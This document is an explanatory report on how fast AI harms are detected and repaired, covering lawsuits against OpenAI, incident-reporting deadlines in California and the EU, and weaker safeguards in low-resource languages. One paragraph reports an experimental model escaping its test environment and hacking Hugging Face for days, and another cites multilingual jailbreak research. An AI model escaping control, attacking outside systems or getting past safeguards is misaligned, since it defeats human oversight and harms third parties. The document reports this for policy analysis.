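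Outside research on slow-developing harms also takes time, and the product changes during the study. The Florida complaint cites a four-week study from the MIT Media Lab in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. Four weeks is too short to reveal a harm that takes six months to appear. The link could also run the other way, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, so a six-month study begun at launch would have covered two or three versions.

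### Cases from 2026

A fix can have faults of its own. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. About two months later the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of these protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Fortune notes that the allegations in the states' lawsuits may all concern events before the new version, so the suits are weak evidence about the current product. The Common Sense Media findings are more relevant.

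The other case involved a system that OpenAI was still testing. In July 2026 an experimental model got out of its test environment and spent days hacking Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). A letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) cites a Reuters headline that OpenAI did not notice for a week. OpenAI controlled that system and could watch everything it did, whereas a company has much less chance of noticing what happens after a customer acts on a chatbot's advice.

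Recognizing a fault doesn't always lead to a fix. Judges have known for years that chatbots sometimes invent court cases that sound real. According to the Florida Attorney General, a Florida appeals judge spoke in 2024 of growing concern among his colleagues, and later said that the number of filings showing misuse of AI had risen. Courts have fined lawyers up to $10,000 for citing invented cases. Chatbots may well make this mistake less often now, but the number of bad filings can keep rising if lawyers' use of chatbots grows faster than the error rate falls.

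### What companies must report, and when

Laws in California and the European Union now require some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

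Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed and Meta refused to sign, sets specific deadlines. It gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

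Article 73 of the Act sets similar limits of two, ten and 15 days for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

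The table applies the deadlines to the invented services from the exposure example, with the same failure rate and weekly use. It shows how many additional dangerous answers people would receive if the company recognised the fault but did not fix it until the last permitted day.

| Deadline | Where it applies | Further dangerous answers, 1 billion users | Further dangerous answers, 10 million users |
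|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 143 | 1 |
| 2 days | EU, critical infrastructure | 286 | 3 |
| 10 days | EU, death | 1,429 | 14 |
| 15 days | EU, serious harm to health; SB 53, other critical incidents | 2,143 | 21 |

The same deadline therefore allows 100 times as much harm at the larger service. At ChatGPT's pace in autumn 2026, a service would also gain about 50 million weekly users during a 15-day deadline. These reporting deadlines speed up repair only if a regulator acts on the report or the company fixes the fault while preparing it.

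The reporting deadlines also start only when the company becomes aware of an incident. Adam Raine's family sued more than four months after his death. If OpenAI first heard of the case through the lawsuit, a ten-day limit would have started after a delay of over 130 days, and shortening it to five days would have made almost no difference. The EU code partly addresses this by asking companies to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and to make it easier for users to report them. SB 53 has no comparable list of sources.

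Which incidents count matters as much as how fast companies must report them. SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers injuries caused by a stolen model or a model beyond its developer's control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Neither a suicide after months of conversation nor the flattering update would normally qualify. The EU code includes serious harm to mental health, so it could cover many of the cases in the state lawsuits if they happened in Europe. Even there, somebody must first establish that the model probably played a part, which can require reading many private conversations, as the Brooks case shows.

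### Fewer monitors, more languages

Most of the people who exposed these faults were American. They included bereaved families and their lawyers, journalists, a former OpenAI researcher, children's advocates and state prosecutors. They could work quickly partly because newspapers could analyse thousands of conversations and courts can order a company to hand over chat logs. Many of the countries where AI use is now growing have fewer people doing this work, and most have no AI incident rules with deadlines like those in California and the EU.

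This matters little for a fault that affects everyone. If ChatGPT gives the same wrong dose in English and Swahili, American doctors will probably notice first, and the repair will reach Kenya the same day. It matters more for faults that occur only in one language or one kind of use. Suppose 100 million people use a service in a group of such languages, and one use in 10 million goes dangerously wrong there and nowhere else. If each person uses the service ten times a week, there will be 100 dangerous failures a week. The company will take about a year to collect 100 reports if it hears of one failure in 50, and almost ten years if it hears of one in 500.

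Safeguards tend to be weaker in "low-resource" languages, those with little digital text. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, put harmful requests to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in several languages. Unsafe answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The ratio may have shrunk, since newer models are much better at most languages, but a model's skill in a language doesn't show how safe it is in that language. A company has to test the safeguards separately, with people who know how speakers of the language describe an illness or a suicidal thought.

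For its work on mental health, OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, including people who have practised in 60 countries. That is broad for a single company but under half of the 147 economies in Microsoft's data. OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations gives no results by language, so an outsider can't tell whether the improvement from 27% to 92% holds in Hausa or Khmer.

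Replaying old conversations through a new model, as OpenAI does before release, is unlikely to fill the gap. The sample leaves out people who gave up because ChatGPT answered badly in their language, and they may return when a better model arrives. Later users in Asia and Africa may also know less English than the early ones, so more conversations would be in the least-tested languages.

What people use AI for also differs by country. Schoolwork dominates in poorer countries. Daepp and Slaughter found that leisure took up a larger share of use in richer ones, as did personal care, which includes health and mental health, to a lesser extent. Warnings from rich countries may therefore reveal faults in companionship and health advice fairly well, but miss faults in how a chatbot teaches mathematics to pupils who have no textbook to check it against.

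Automatic monitoring across languages is possible in principle. Daepp and Slaughter wrote instructions in English for a program that sorted conversations in many languages by purpose. It matched the agreed judgement of two human reviewers fairly well, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they tested it on only 756 conversations from 58 people, too few to show how well it worked in any one language. Telling homework from leisure is also easier than spotting dangerous advice.

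### Is there time to adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that society has time, citing evidence that organisations change slowly and that AI use is shallow. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organisational change will do more to set the pace of its effects. They want institutions reformed and don't conclude that governments can wait. They call society's ability to withstand and recover from harm the most neglected defence.

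The opposing view is that consumer use and frequent releases are already moving too fast for detection to keep up. Bengio and colleagues, who describe the "evidence dilemma", give the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud and blackmail as an example. Researchers have documented many cases but have limited systematic data on how common or severe they are. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, yet most risk management is still voluntary. The states that sued OpenAI go further and argue that the harms were foreseeable and that the company put profit before safety.

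Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a third position in April 2025, saying that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them while the stakes are fairly low. The Florida Attorney General quotes this statement against him. The flattery incident partly supports Altman, because real use revealed within days a fault that internal tests had missed. But his argument depends on faults appearing while few people are exposed, which is not true of slow harms or of updates that reach everyone at once.

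Part of the disagreement is about different routes to harm. Before an AI system can misdirect aircraft or change how a hospital treats patients, an organisation has to adopt it, and each step gives someone a chance to object. Judging by the evidence about firms, this protection is real for now. But in the cases in the lawsuits, a teenager opened a free or cheap app at home, with no employer, doctor or teacher involved. Slow adoption by institutions did not delay his access, and it may have done harm, because schools and health services that were slow to learn about chatbots were also slow to ask their pupils and patients about them.

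The invented court cases fall between the two. Law is one of the most cautious professions, but lawyers could use a chatbot without waiting for their firms to adopt one, and its errors reached the courts that way. Where staff use AI at work before their employer has rules for it, measures of adoption by firms will overstate the time available. The American figures suggest that the gap between use by workers and adoption by firms could be large.

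Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a few terrible cases among hundreds of millions of users do not show that harm is common, and that newspapers report the worst cases. The available data can't show how common harm is. OpenAI has estimated how many users are in distress, but its estimates don't show whether ChatGPT made them better or worse. Finding out would require comparing similar people who do and don't use chatbots, over a year or more, in several countries.

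Companies could also settle some of the dispute about speed by publishing the dates on which they released, recognised and removed each serious fault. OpenAI did this for the flattering update, so its detection and repair times are known to within a day. No similar record exists for emotional reliance or the delusions described in the lawsuits, so anyone measuring those delays has to work them out from court filings and company announcements.
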